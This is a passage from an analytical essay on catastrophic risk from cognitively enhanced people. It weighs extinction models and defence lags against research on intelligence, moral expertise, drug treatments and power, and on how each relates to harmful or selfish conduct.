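The mathematician Joshua Cooper made a similar argument four years before Sotos. In *Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox*, Cooper (2013) tried to explain why we see so little evidence of intelligent aliens when Earth doesn't seem special. He argued that a civilisation with computers good enough for building rockets will almost immediately use them to reverse-engineer its own genetics, and that some individual will then design a pathogen that kills everyone.

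Sotos offers his model as an answer to the same puzzle. In it, half of the surviving civilisations fail in each period equal to the median lifespan, so after 80 such periods only about one in 10^24 would be left. This explanation works only if every civilisation develops advanced biotechnology before it starts colonising other stars, and if the risk never falls. A civilisation that steadily reduced its risk could escape.

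In Cooper's model, however, a civilisation lasts about 8,000 years, much longer than the decades to centuries that Sotos predicts. This is probably mainly because each attack in Cooper's model kills only about half the population. That includes about half the potential attackers, so the next attack takes about twice as long to come.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect is. Suppose eight billion people suffer their first attack after one year on average, and each attack halves the population, which never recovers. The second attack then comes two years after the first, the third four years after that, and so on. Ten attacks take about a thousand years and leave about eight million people. The eleventh takes roughly another thousand years.

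Cooper's 8,000 years is the time until extinction, whereas Sotos measures the time until civilisation collapses. A single attack that killed half of humanity would easily meet Bostrom's definition of devastation, thousands of years before Cooper's civilisation went extinct. Cooper's longer figure therefore doesn't imply that the first such attack is far off.

### Whether defences would catch up

The most important objection to all these models is that defences improve too. The same biology that helps an attacker also helps people who make vaccines and tests, who far outnumber attackers. Researchers developed COVID-19 vaccines faster than any earlier vaccine. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability can close once protection becomes affordable, though he thinks this may never happen with nuclear weapons.

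Sotos agrees that defence can improve and that machine intelligence will help, but he gives several reasons why defence tends to lag behind attack. A microbe can spread widely before anyone has developed and distributed a countermeasure. Like Persson and Savulescu, he thinks repairing damage takes more knowledge than causing it. Defenders also have to make sure that a vaccine is safe, a requirement attackers don't face with a weapon.

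He thinks COVID-19 was a fairly easy test. Distancing worked when people practised it, and a vaccine turned out to be possible, whereas 40 years of research had failed to produce one for HIV.

The point about timing is the strongest, because greater intelligence would remove only part of the defenders' delay. An enhanced scientist might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and health workers would have to deliver them. An attacker with a contagious disease needs no such network, because the victims spread it.

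The other points apply mainly to defences designed after the threat is known. Filtering the air in buildings works even against new airborne germs, and it doesn't require a deep understanding of them. Defenders can also start early. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argues that because researchers have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, several layers of defence should be built now, before the ability to make AI-enabled bioweapons matures.

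Sotos's formula gives a rough estimate of the risk from a delay in developing defences. If good defences arrive 30 years after the dangerous technology, 10,000 actors who each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of ending civilisation create a risk of about 3% over those 30 years. With a million actors who are each ten times more reliable, the risk is about 26%. With 180,000 actors who each have a one-in-a-million yearly chance, civilisation would almost certainly end before the defences were ready.

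## Whether intelligence or treatment improves conduct

The danger during those 30 years would depend partly on how likely each capable person is to act. Harris expects greater intelligence to lower that chance, and Persson and Savulescu hope that biomedical treatment will. Researchers have studied both ideas in ordinary people, mostly in situations where little is at stake.

### Cooperation that pays

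The clearest experiments on intelligence use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016), two players who cooperate earn 48 points each, and two who defect earn 25 each. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. A player therefore always earns more in a single round by defecting, whatever the other does, but two players who defect earn only about half as much as two who cooperate.

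The players were students at the University of Warwick. They took a test of reasoning with visual patterns, and two days later the researchers put the higher and lower scorers into separate sessions without telling them why. They then played for 45 minutes. After each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play again, and otherwise everyone got a new partner.

At first, both groups cooperated about equally often. The rate then rose to between 80 and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

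Much of the gap arose because low scorers were more likely to defect just after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them two points, but they then lost far more when their partner stopped cooperating. In another game, where breaking a successful arrangement brought no immediate gain, the two groups did equally well. The high scorers were no more lenient towards defectors, and may have punished them more reliably.

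The more intelligent students don't seem to have been kinder either. When the researchers asked the students whether they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice, the two groups gave similar answers. The more intelligent group was mainly better at sticking to a plan that paid.

The researchers also ran the game with only a 50% chance of another round. Cooperation was then low in both groups, except in one unusual session. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose some partners cooperate until someone betrays them and the rest always defect. With a 75% chance of another round, a player does better by acting like the first kind than by always defecting if the first kind make up at least 16% of partners. With a 50% chance, they have to make up at least 38%, and with no chance of another round, defecting is better whatever their share.

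A greatly enhanced person might be in that last position with everyone else, because nobody could retaliate. If intelligence helps people judge whether cooperation benefits them, it should also help them notice when it no longer does.

Some evidence suggests that intelligent people also cooperate when it costs them something. Proto and colleagues cite an experiment by Burks and others in which one player sent money to another, who could return some of it. The two didn't play again, so the second player had no selfish reason to return anything. More intelligent players sent more money when they went first. When they went second, they returned more to partners who had been generous, but less to partners who hadn't. This looks like a real sense of fairness, though the sums were small and the fairness depended on how the other person had behaved.

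Enhanced people would also have to deal with people much less capable than themselves. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a second experiment, with 214 participants in Heidelberg, that compared groups separated by intelligence score with mixed groups. Lower scorers cooperated more and earned more in mixed groups, apparently because they learned from the others. Higher scorers earned less in mixed groups and were slower to resume cooperating after a partner defected. The mixed groups still earned more on average than the separate ones.

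The players in those groups didn't know how intelligent their partners were. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) found that telling players reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. When players had to coordinate on one of two outcomes, the more intelligent ones tried to force the outcome they preferred, although they gave way when the outcomes were more unequal. An enhanced person would probably know who was less intelligent, so these results may be a better guide to how they would behave than the high cooperation rates among matched students.

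### Intelligence and crime

Crime records cover more serious conduct and far more people. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by...*, linked the intelligence scores of 700,514 Swedish men to their convictions up to 2009. The men had been tested at about 18 for military service and scored from one to nine. Across the whole scale, the lower a man's score, the more likely he was to have a conviction for violence. Among the full brothers in the study, those with a violent conviction averaged 3.9 and the others 5.2.

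Intelligence might not be the cause, since a troubled home could both lower a boy's score and make him violent. The researchers therefore compared brothers, who share much of their upbringing. The association was about half as strong between full brothers. Errors in the test probably explain part of that drop, because they matter more when the people compared are similar, but they don't explain all of it. So family background seems to account for some of the link, but most of it remains.

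Even the remaining part of the link may not all be due to intelligence. Frisell and colleagues point out that comparing brothers can't separate intelligence from traits such as impulsiveness that run in families to a similar degree. They also think less intelligent offenders are probably easier to identify and do worse under interrogation, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

*Intelligence and criminal behavior in a total birth cohort* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar pattern among Finnish men born in 1987. Offending fell fairly steadily as intelligence rose, though the trend may change at the very lowest and highest scores. According to the psychologist Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, the study covered more than 20,000 men, nearly all those born that year, and used crime records from age 15 to 21.

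The main study of people at the top of the IQ scale, who matter most here, found that higher intelligence went with more self-reported offending, not less. In *Criminal Genius*, the criminologist Oleson (2016) asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 which of 72 offences they had ever committed, from abusing privileges at work to homicide. He compared them with 756 people whose average IQ was about 115. The high-IQ group reported higher rates for 50 of the 72 offences.

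Oleson's study is much weaker evidence than the Swedish records. He recruited his high-IQ group from a society for people with very high IQs, elite universities and prisons, but his comparison group contained only students on a distance-learning course and no prisoners. Recruiting the groups so differently could by itself produce a difference in the crimes they reported. He also had to estimate some IQs from things like education and occupation, and some people may have exaggerated or invented their crimes.

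Still, self-reports can reveal crimes that the police never discovered. Marvelli (2017), reviewing Oleson's book *Criminal Genius*, notes that the high-IQ offenders were less likely to be arrested, prosecuted and sentenced. If very intelligent people are better at avoiding conviction, official records are least reliable for the people who most resemble enhanced humans.

The Nordic records deserve more weight than Oleson's survey. They are good evidence that more intelligent people tend to be less violent, within the normal range of intelligence, but weaker evidence that intelligence causes the difference.

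### Ethics professors

Harris's theory also implies that people who understand right and wrong better will behave better. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) compared ethics professors, who study the subject for a living, with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. These groups are presumably about equally intelligent, so the comparison tests moral expertise rather than intelligence.

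Many of the 18 measures that Schwitzgebel and Rust report concern small everyday duties. They sent professors emails that appeared to come from undergraduates. Ethicists answered 62%, other philosophers 59% and other professors 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. At conferences, ethicists were no better at taking their rubbish away or paying the registration fee. Of the books off the shelf in university libraries, 8.5% of ethics books were missing, compared with 5.7% of other philosophy books.

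The ethicists held stricter views. For example, 60% of them rated regularly eating mammal meat as morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of other philosophers and 45% of other professors.

Survey results on charity show why self-reports should be treated with caution. About 66% of ethicists said they had given away at least 3% of their income, compared with 42% of other philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half the people they surveyed that $10 would go to a charity if they replied. This raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%, but left it at 59% among ethicists.

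Across 17 of the measures, ethicists averaged a 30.1% rate of breaking the relevant norm, compared with 31.0% for other philosophers. Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) describes a later survey of 417 German-speaking professors that used the same approach. Ethicists again behaved no better on most issues, though this time they reported eating less meat.

Expertise in ethics seems to change what people believe much more than what they do. This weakens Harris's argument but doesn't refute it, because the duties studied were mostly trivial. Someone who forgets to answer an email may still refuse to take part in a massacre. Schwitzgebel and Rust leave open whether ethicists are better at resisting false ideologies.

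### Educated perpetrators

History gives little reason to assume that more intelligent people behave better. The philosopher Martin Heidegger endorsed Nazism. In January 1942, 15 senior German officials met at Wannsee, near Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and more than half of them had doctorates.

Cases like these prove that education doesn't rule out atrocity. They can't show whether educated people are more or less likely to commit one, because senior officials in most modern states are well educated, whether or not those states commit atrocities.

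In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologists Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog examined the biographies of several hundred violent Islamists from Muslim countries and found that graduates were over-represented. Among those whose subject of study was known, about 45% had studied engineering, roughly four times the expected share.

Gambetta and Hertog found little support for the explanation that these groups recruit engineers to make bombs. They put more weight on thwarted careers in countries with too few good jobs for graduates, and on a liking for order and clear answers that may also draw people to engineering. Engineers were also over-represented on the violent far right but rare in violent left-wing groups, which suggests that the content of the ideology matters, not just a general attraction to violence.

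Almost no engineers become terrorists, so the finding is no reason to distrust engineers in general. But in Sotos's formula, a group whose members are four times as likely to act creates four times the risk, even if each member's chance of acting is tiny. The finding also shows that the usual link between ability and good conduct can reverse for one rare kind of violence, including among people with useful technical skills.

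### Oxytocin

If intelligence doesn't reliably improve motives, a treatment might improve them directly. Oxytocin, which people can take as a nasal spray, became the best-known candidate after Michael Kosfeld and colleagues published *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005). Men in the experiment could send money to a stranger, who received three times as much and could choose how much to return. Of the 29 men who took oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum amount, compared with 6 of the 29 who took a placebo.

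Oxytocin made no clear difference to how much money the strangers chose to return, which was the test of their trustworthiness. A drug that made people more trusting without making them more trustworthy could make them easier to cheat.

The effect on trust has not held up well either. In *A registered replication study on oxytocin and trust* (2020), Carolyn Declerck and colleagues, including one of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 677 people after publishing their plan. They found no overall effect.

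Persson and Savulescu base their worry about favouritism on experiments with imaginary dilemmas, in which people could sacrifice one person to save several others. After taking oxytocin, participants were more willing to sacrifice someone of a different race than someone of their own. Conflicts between groups often lead to mass violence, so a treatment with this effect might make those conflicts worse. However, other oxytocin findings have failed to replicate, so this one may also be unreliable.

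### Serotonin drugs in the laboratory

Many antidepressants raise the activity of serotonin, a chemical that carries signals between brain cells. In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), the neuroscientist Molly Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers a single dose of one of these drugs, citalopram. Afterwards the volunteers were less willing to approve of directly killing one person to save several. They were also less likely to reject an unfair offer of money, a choice that would have punished the person who made it.

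Someone who thinks that five lives outweigh one would say that the drug worsened people's judgement. A society whose members are reluctant to punish unfairness may also be easier to exploit.

In a 2015 experiment by Crockett and another team, volunteers made real choices about whether to give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks that they or a stranger would receive. On a placebo, they gave up about 35p per shock to spare themselves and 44p to spare the stranger. On citalopram, they gave up about 60p and 73p.

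This is better evidence than answers to imaginary dilemmas, because the shocks and the money were real. The drug seems to have made people more averse to pain in general, including their own. But the largest temptation was a modest sum of money, and the effect came from one dose on one day.

### A trial with violent men

The most demanding test so far is a recent Australian trial, *Sertraline to reduce recidivism in impulsive violent offenders (ReINVEST)* (Butler, Akpanekpo and colleagues, 2025), which recruited 630 highly impulsive men, each with at least two convictions for violence. All the men took sertraline, another serotonin antidepressant, for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned each man to a year of either sertraline or an identical-looking placebo, and counted new offences using court records.

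Within the year, 22.6% of the men in the sertraline group committed a violent offence that led to a conviction, and so did 22.5% of the placebo group. Allowing for chance, the drug could have reduced the risk by as much as a quarter or increased it by about a third.

Five people involved in the research gave a more hopeful account in The Independent's *Antidepressant shows surprising impact in reducing domestic violence, major trial finds*. They emphasised domestic violence, where 19.1% of the sertraline group and 24.8% of the placebo group had offended after one year, rising to 28.2% and 35.7% after two. They called the whole approach, including the support the men received, "a proven intervention".

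That goes too far. If the drug did nothing, a gap at least as large as the one after a year would still appear about 9% of the time. For the two-year gap, the figure is only about 4%, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, and when people make many comparisons, some will look impressive by luck. The result justifies little more than another trial of the drug's effect on domestic violence.

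In the first four weeks, the men's anger fell by 35% and their impulsiveness by 20%, according to the article, but there was no placebo group at that stage. When the drug was later compared with a placebo, it made no visible difference to violent convictions in general. A large improvement in measured mood can therefore be a poor guide to what people will do.

By the end of the year only 204 of the 630 men were still taking part. The trial therefore tested the effect of offering sertraline more than the effect of taking it, and the drug might do more for people who take it reliably. But these men had all volunteered and had already completed a month of treatment. If two-thirds of such a group drop out within a year, a voluntary programme that depends on a daily pill would probably lose many of the people it most needed to keep.

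The support the men received may have helped more than the drug. Staff telephoned them every week, saw them every month and ran a 24-hour crisis line. *Structured psychiatric care and psychosocial support during placebo participation* (Akpanekpo, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared the men who took the placebo with men who left before the random assignment. The placebo group committed about 0.19 fewer violent offences and 0.37 fewer domestic violence offences per man over a year.

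The researchers adjusted for differences between the two groups, but the adjustment may not fully account for them. The men who left had more past offences and were more likely to have been in juvenile detention, and some left for reasons connected with new or existing charges. If the effect is real, it came partly from having people around who noticed when something was going wrong, so it reflects an outside check as much as a change of character.

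### Attention drugs, MDMA and psilocybin

Savulescu and Harris disagreed about whether Ritalin helps children through self-control or through better thinking. There is now more evidence that it and similar drugs affect conduct. According to MIMS's *ADHD drug treatment helps prevent suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidents*, a study of 148,581 people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) linked drug treatment to less crime. Most of those who began treatment took methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin. With treatment, first offences were about 13% less common and repeat offences about 25% less common.

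BMJ Group's *Findings should help inform clinical practice and the debate on ADHD drug* (2025) describes the study as observational, meaning nobody assigned the treatment at random. The researchers designed their analysis to imitate a randomised trial as closely as they could, but people who start treatment may differ in other ways from those who don't. Even so, this is some of the best evidence that a drug can improve conduct outside a laboratory. It applies to people with a disorder of attention and self-control, so it suggests little about healthy people who plan carefully.

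MDMA (ecstasy) has stronger effects on feelings. In *MDMA enhances emotional empathy and prosocial behavior* (2014), Cédric Hysek and colleagues gave it to 32 healthy volunteers, who felt more empathy and divided money more generously. These effects were clearest in men. The volunteers also became worse at recognising negative emotions in other people's faces, which could be a serious drawback in someone with power over others.

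The psychedelic psilocybin had a narrower effect in a similar experiment by Thomas Pokorny and colleagues, *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making* (2017). It increased volunteers' emotional empathy but hardly changed their answers to moral dilemmas.

Both drugs wear off within hours, and nobody could safely take either all the time. Some people describe lasting changes after a psychedelic experience. Such a change would be evidence of reliability only if it showed up months later in how the person behaved when they had to give something up and didn't know anyone was watching.

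### Beyond the people studied

The studies of intelligence cover a narrow range of IQs compared with the proposed enhancements. In the Heidelberg experiment, the low scorers had IQs of about 76 to 106 and the high scorers about 102 to 127. The Swedish scale puts the top 4% of men, those with IQs above about 126, in a single category, so it can't show differences among them. Benson-Tilsen's target is seven standard deviations above average, an IQ of 205.

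In the Swedish data, a man of average intelligence had a roughly 5.5% chance of being convicted of a violent crime. If the pattern continued unchanged up to an IQ of 205, which is unrealistic, the chance at that level would be about one in 100,000. If only the weaker association between full brothers reflects a real effect of intelligence, the same extrapolation would give about one in 740. These estimates differ more than a hundredfold, and the pattern could also change at very high IQs.

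Enhanced people would also differ from people who are naturally intelligent. Someone who has always been clever has usually done well at school and found a good job, and so has more to lose from committing a crime. Part of that advantage comes from being ahead of others, and that part might disappear if everyone became cleverer together. An adult who gained intelligence from an implant would still have their old habits and grievances.

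Average improvements can also mislead, because a small number of people commit much of the serious violence. *The 1 % of the population accountable for 63 % of all violent crime convictions* examined Swedish convictions from 1973 to 2004. It found that 3.9% of people had a conviction for violence, and that the 1% with three or more accounted for most of the total. A treatment could make the other 99% gentler and barely change the number of convictions.

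Greater intelligence may even worsen the conduct of some dangerous people. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* describes intelligence as generally weakly associated with psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes callousness and manipulation. Raising everyone's intelligence would therefore probably leave about as many psychopathic people as before, and each of them would be more capable.

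*Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* found that young people with higher estimated IQs were less likely to be rearrested for a serious crime. But the effect of intelligence depended partly on how psychopathic they were, and one theory is that people who are both clever and manipulative are especially likely to behave antisocially. Frisell and colleagues also mention clinical studies in which higher intelligence seemed to be associated with more violence among people with psychopathic personalities. This evidence is thin, but it concerns the group for whom a mistake would do the most harm.

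A convincing trial would also need far more people than researchers could recruit. The sertraline group in Australia had 319 people. If nobody in a treated group of that size ever did some terrible thing, researchers could be 95% confident only that fewer than about one in 106 people like them would do it. To show with the same confidence that the figure was below one in a million, they would have to follow three million treated people and find no cases.

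In practice, researchers have to study something more common, such as assault, and hope that whatever reduces it also reduces the rarer crime. It may not. The Australian researchers expected sertraline to work best on sudden, emotional violence and less well on planned violence, and an attempt to end civilisation would almost certainly be planned.

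## Whether power makes people behave worse

The people in these studies had little power over anyone else, but a greatly enhanced person might have a lot. In 1887 the historian Lord Acton wrote that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely". LeadershipNow's *Corruptible* (2022) explains that Acton was rebuking a bishop for his indifference to the torture and execution of innocent people.

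Acton could be right for three reasons. Power may make decent people worse. It may let people do what they had always been willing to do. Or it may attract bad people, in which case the powerful would be worse than average even if holding power had no effect on them.

Each explanation calls for a different precaution. If power mainly attracts bad people, developers could reduce the danger by inviting people to be enhanced instead of taking applications. If power mainly reveals faults people already had, a good enough test of character would help. If power makes people worse, even a perfect test beforehand would not be enough, and only limiting their power would be safe.

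### How to tell the three apart

Watching politicians can't show whether power attracts people who behave badly, changes people, or reveals what they were already like, because politicians both sought power and got it. A better test would measure people's character and then give power to some of them at random. Since none of them would have chosen power, attraction couldn't explain the results. If power changes people, even those who did well on the character test should then behave worse, whereas if it only reveals character, mainly those who did badly should. To study attraction, researchers would let people choose between a powerful role and an ordinary one, and compare the characters of the two groups.

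Even then, when someone passes the test and later misbehaves, it is hard to tell whether power changed them or revealed something the test missed. For example, a person who turns down a small bribe and accepts a large one may have been willing to accept a large one all along.

### Leaders chosen at random

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, came close to this design. In their first experiment, with 478 business students in Switzerland, they picked 162 at random to be leaders and made the rest followers. Each leader decided anonymously how to divide points that were worth money. By default the leader got 220 points and each follower 190. A leader with one follower could instead give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or gain 50 points by a choice that took 60 from the follower, which left the pair with 10 points fewer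 in total.

Some leaders had three followers instead of one, and some had a fourth option, which gave them an extra 150 points but reduced their followers' total by 180. An estimated 39% of leaders with one follower and three options chose selfishly. The figure was 61% with three followers, 59% with the fourth option and 78% with both.

These differences are large, but they don't necessarily mean that power changed anyone. The fourth option gave leaders a bigger temptation as well as more power. Leaders with three followers also spread the same harm more thinly, since each follower lost only 20 points when the leader took 50. Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to stealing public money, where each taxpayer loses very little.

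The second experiment, with 240 students, tested whether leaders would break a rule they had agreed to. The researchers first asked what a responsible leader would do. Only about 3% named the selfish option, and everyone learned the result. The 168 leaders then made 15 decisions in three stages. All began with one follower and three options. In the second stage, 72 of them, picked at random, got two more followers, and in the third they got the very selfish option.

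Nearly all the leaders said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose selfishly. Among the leaders who said this, 19% of those who gained power kept to that standard throughout the last two stages, compared with 47% of those whose power stayed the same. For leaders who gained power, the estimated chance of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then to 39%, while for the others it stayed at about 14%. Most of the increase came with the new option rather than the extra followers.

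The students had filled in a personality questionnaire some weeks earlier. Those who scored higher on honesty made fewer selfish choices at first, but the researchers found no sign that honesty weakened the effect of power. This weakens the case for using a questionnaire to select safe people, but with only 168 leaders, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate protective effect.

Power had a stronger effect on leaders with more testosterone. The researchers measured the hormone but did not alter it, so some related trait could be responsible. The finding therefore gives at most limited support to Persson and Savulescu's suggestion of reducing male aggression.

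### Power and moral reasoning

Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same game in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019) to study how leaders think. After learning their role but before dividing the money, leaders answered questions about three moral dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give a fatal overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The test measures how much weight people give to general principles rather than their own interests, other people's approval or existing rules.

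Leaders with three followers scored about 7 points lower than leaders with one on a test using moral dilemmas, where the average score was 39 out of 100. The dilemmas had nothing to do with the game, so even a trivial kind of power may affect moral thinking in general. If so, this is a problem for Harris, who relies on enhancement helping people see more clearly what is right, because power might impair that judgement.

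However, the leaders with more followers did not behave more selfishly. The table shows the share of leaders who made a selfish choice in each experiment.

| Leader's situation | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

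In the later experiment, only the extra option made a clear difference. That difference was no longer statistically significant when Giurge and colleagues included 14 leaders they had excluded because their groups were too small to guarantee anonymity. The evidence that worse moral reasoning led to more selfish choices was only suggestive.

The finding that holds up best is that people take more when they can. This is a more modest claim than Acton's, but it would matter a great deal for someone with almost unlimited options.

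### Why the larger reviews disagree

The most direct test of Acton's claim is a meta-analysis by Zhang and Wei (2023) in the *Journal of Business and Psychology*. It combined results from 132 samples, so it should be more reliable than any one experiment. It found that people with more power behaved less ethically, while people with more status, meaning the respect of others, behaved more ethically. But in studies of people who already held power, the link may partly reflect who gets powerful positions.

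*The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) covers only experiments that gave people a temporary sense of power, for example by asking them to remember a time when they had power over someone. Across 106 results from 14,871 people, feeling powerful made no clear difference on average to helping, giving or cooperating.

The two reviews are compatible because they measured different things, and someone can give more to charity and also cheat more. Recalling an experience of power for a few minutes is also very different from holding power for years.

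The average in the second review may hide a difference between public and private behaviour. A sense of power made participants more helpful, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, when other people could see what they did. When nobody could see, it made them less helpful by about half that amount, although this drop narrowly missed statistical significance. If this is right, powerful people are generous when it improves their reputation, and anyone judging an enhanced person by their public conduct would think far too well of them.

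But the data behind this pattern have problems. Zhu and colleagues list 13 results for unseen behaviour, and five are negative numbers whose margins of error are centred on the same number without the minus sign. The researchers may have reversed the signs so that all the results pointed the same way, and forgotten to reverse the margins. But if the minus signs are the mistake, the drop in unseen helpfulness disappears. Two of the ten results for visible behaviour also match two others exactly in group size and share of women, so they may be the same experiments counted twice.

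The largest review, *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), by a team under the management researcher Tyler Sabey, covered 432 papers and nearly 270,000 people. It addressed a different question by testing the theory that power makes people pursue rewards and act more freely, while a lack of power makes them cautious and alert to threats. The evidence supported the theory, and power seemed to affect behaviour more through people's emotions than through their thinking.

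In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business), Sabey compares power to caffeine and links it to helping others and speaking up, but also to aggression, sexual harassment and risky decisions. These mixed effects fit the view that power reveals what people are already like. They also suggest that a well-meaning enhanced person could become dangerous without becoming selfish, by paying more attention to what an experiment could achieve than to how it could go wrong.

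Some of these effects may come from powerlessness rather than power. Schaerer, du Plessis and colleagues (2018) point out in *Low power individuals in social power research* that many studies lack the control groups needed to draw conclusions about low power, and that researchers mostly attribute the differences they find to high power. If powerful people take twice as much as powerless ones, for example, the reason may be that power made people greedier or that powerlessness made them timid.

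### Character, respect and culture

The best evidence that power reveals people's existing character comes from *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012). Moral identity is roughly how central being a moral person is to someone's view of themselves. In a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment, feeling powerful was linked to more selfish behaviour only among people whose moral identity was weak.

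This conflicts with the finding that honesty did not protect leaders. The two teams measured different traits, and moral identity may be the better predictor. If so, screening might work, but people who badly wanted an enhancement would have a strong reason to fake their answers.

Respect seems to affect conduct separately from power, but studies disagree about how. In *Elevated Power Promotes Prosocial Behavior More Than Elevated Status*, Hadar, Simchon and colleagues (2025) report experiments with 824 people in which those in powerful roles were more willing than those in respected roles to do good deeds that could harm their own reputation. In a further study of 150 people, those who felt more powerful gave away more money anonymously, while those who felt more respected gave less. Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for unseen behaviour.

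Zhang and Wei's favourable result for status can still be right. People with a good reputation have more to lose, so they may avoid both scandals and unpopular good deeds. An enhanced person might have power without much respect if ordinary people feared them. Two small studies in *Lacking status hinders prosocial behavior among the powerful* found that powerful people helped others less when they lacked status, but lacking status had no such effect on people with little power.

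The effect of power may also depend on culture. In four studies with 447 people, Cai, Guinote and Kou (2023) found that power was linked to more corruption among people with individualist values and less among people with collectivist ones. This suggests upbringing could affect how people use power, perhaps by teaching them to see it as a responsibility.

Other results don't fit well with this. Zhu and colleagues found no difference between Eastern and Western participants in how power affected helping. Zhang and Wei found that power's effect on moral thinking did more harm where people more readily accept large inequalities of power. China usually scores high on both this acceptance and collectivism, so it is hard to predict how power would affect people there.

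### Who wants power

In the 1971 Stanford prison experiment, students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, and many people took this as proof that power corrupts. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland later studied what kind of person volunteers for a study of prison life. According to *The psychology of political power* (Blog of the APA, 2022), such volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, narcissism and the wish to dominate, and lower on empathy and altruism. The post concludes that power doesn't corrupt but only exposes what was already there. That conclusion is too strong, because Carnahan and McFarland studied who volunteers, not how power affects them.

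*Self-Selection into Corruption* (Brassiolo, Estrada and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the chance to steal attracts dishonest people to a job. The researchers measured participants' honesty using real money, then had them choose between two jobs in a laboratory. When one of the jobs allowed people to steal, it attracted the most dishonest participants and drove away the most honest.

Outside the laboratory, dishonest people don't always seek public office. PONARS Eurasia's *Self-selection into the public sector when corruption is widespread* reports that in countries with little corruption, students who want government jobs tend to be more ethical than their classmates. Even in Russia, where corruption is common, students inclined to cheat preferred the private sector, particularly finance. Dishonest people may go wherever they expect the most profit.

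An enhancement that brought great wealth and influence would presumably attract them strongly. This is a problem for any voluntary programme that accepts every applicant, including the second stage of Gordon and Ragonese's plan, which would offer cognitive enhancement to anyone who had first undergone moral enhancement.

### From a few dollars to overwhelming power

In the second Swiss experiment, leaders earned $59 on average and their followers lost small sums. People who would take a few dollars from a stranger might still be horrified at the idea of injuring one, so people are probably less ready to do serious harm than these games suggest.

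In other ways, the games probably make power look safer than it is. The leaders were students who held power for only about an hour. They had no flatterers or rivals to fear, and they didn't spend years getting used to being obeyed. The games also can't test Seth Herd's idea that people become kinder once their power is completely secure, because no one in a laboratory has power that secure.

The games resemble the case of an enhanced person in one important way, which is that the leaders faced almost no outside checks. They were anonymous, and their followers could not retaliate. Even so, in the experiment by Giurge and colleagues, about three-quarters of the leaders with three options chose not to enrich themselves at their followers' expense. This counts against the view that people treat others well only out of fear. But the remaining quarter is still a lot of people if each of them could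 do serious damage.

If power doubled the chance of misuse, as it doubled selfish choices in the first Swiss experiment, the median time to catastrophe in Sotos's model with 10,000 capable actors would fall from about 700 years to about 350. That would be a serious loss, but a tenfold increase in the number of actors would cut the median to about 70 years. The doubling is a guess, and no experiment shows that power has the same effect on mass murder as on petty greed.

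### Rulers and officials

Hereditary monarchy came fairly close to assigning power at random, because heirs did not have to seek the throne. In *History's Masters* (2020), the economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Inbreeding, which arose largely independently of the condition of their countries, had made some of these rulers less intelligent. States did better under more able monarchs where the monarch's power was largely unchecked, but ability made no visible difference where parliaments constrained the monarch.

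This is some evidence that a clever absolute ruler is better for a state than a foolish one. It is much weaker evidence about rulers' morals, because one measure of success was gaining territory. A clever king could have been good for his own country and terrible for its neighbours.

Studies of modern officials show more clearly what happens when a check appears or disappears. Until late 2002, United Nations diplomats in New York could safely ignore parking fines. Raymond Fisman and Edward Miguel (2007) found that diplomats from more corrupt countries left far more fines unpaid, while those from some countries, such as Norway, left none. The city then gained the right to confiscate offenders' number plates, and unpaid fines fell by almost 98%. So the diplomats' habits and values strongly affected whether they paid while nobody could punish them, but had very little effect afterwards.

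Elections seem to have a smaller effect of the same kind. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan (2011) used audits of Brazilian towns to compare mayors who could stand for re-election with mayors in their final term. Those who could stand again misused 27% less public money.

Mayors who want another term risk losing votes if they behave badly, and diplomats risk losing their number plates. An upload that could outthink the police would have much less to fear from such penalties. It would be more like the diplomats before 2002, who didn't risk losing their plates, though some of them behaved perfectly well.

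## How many people would want mass destruction

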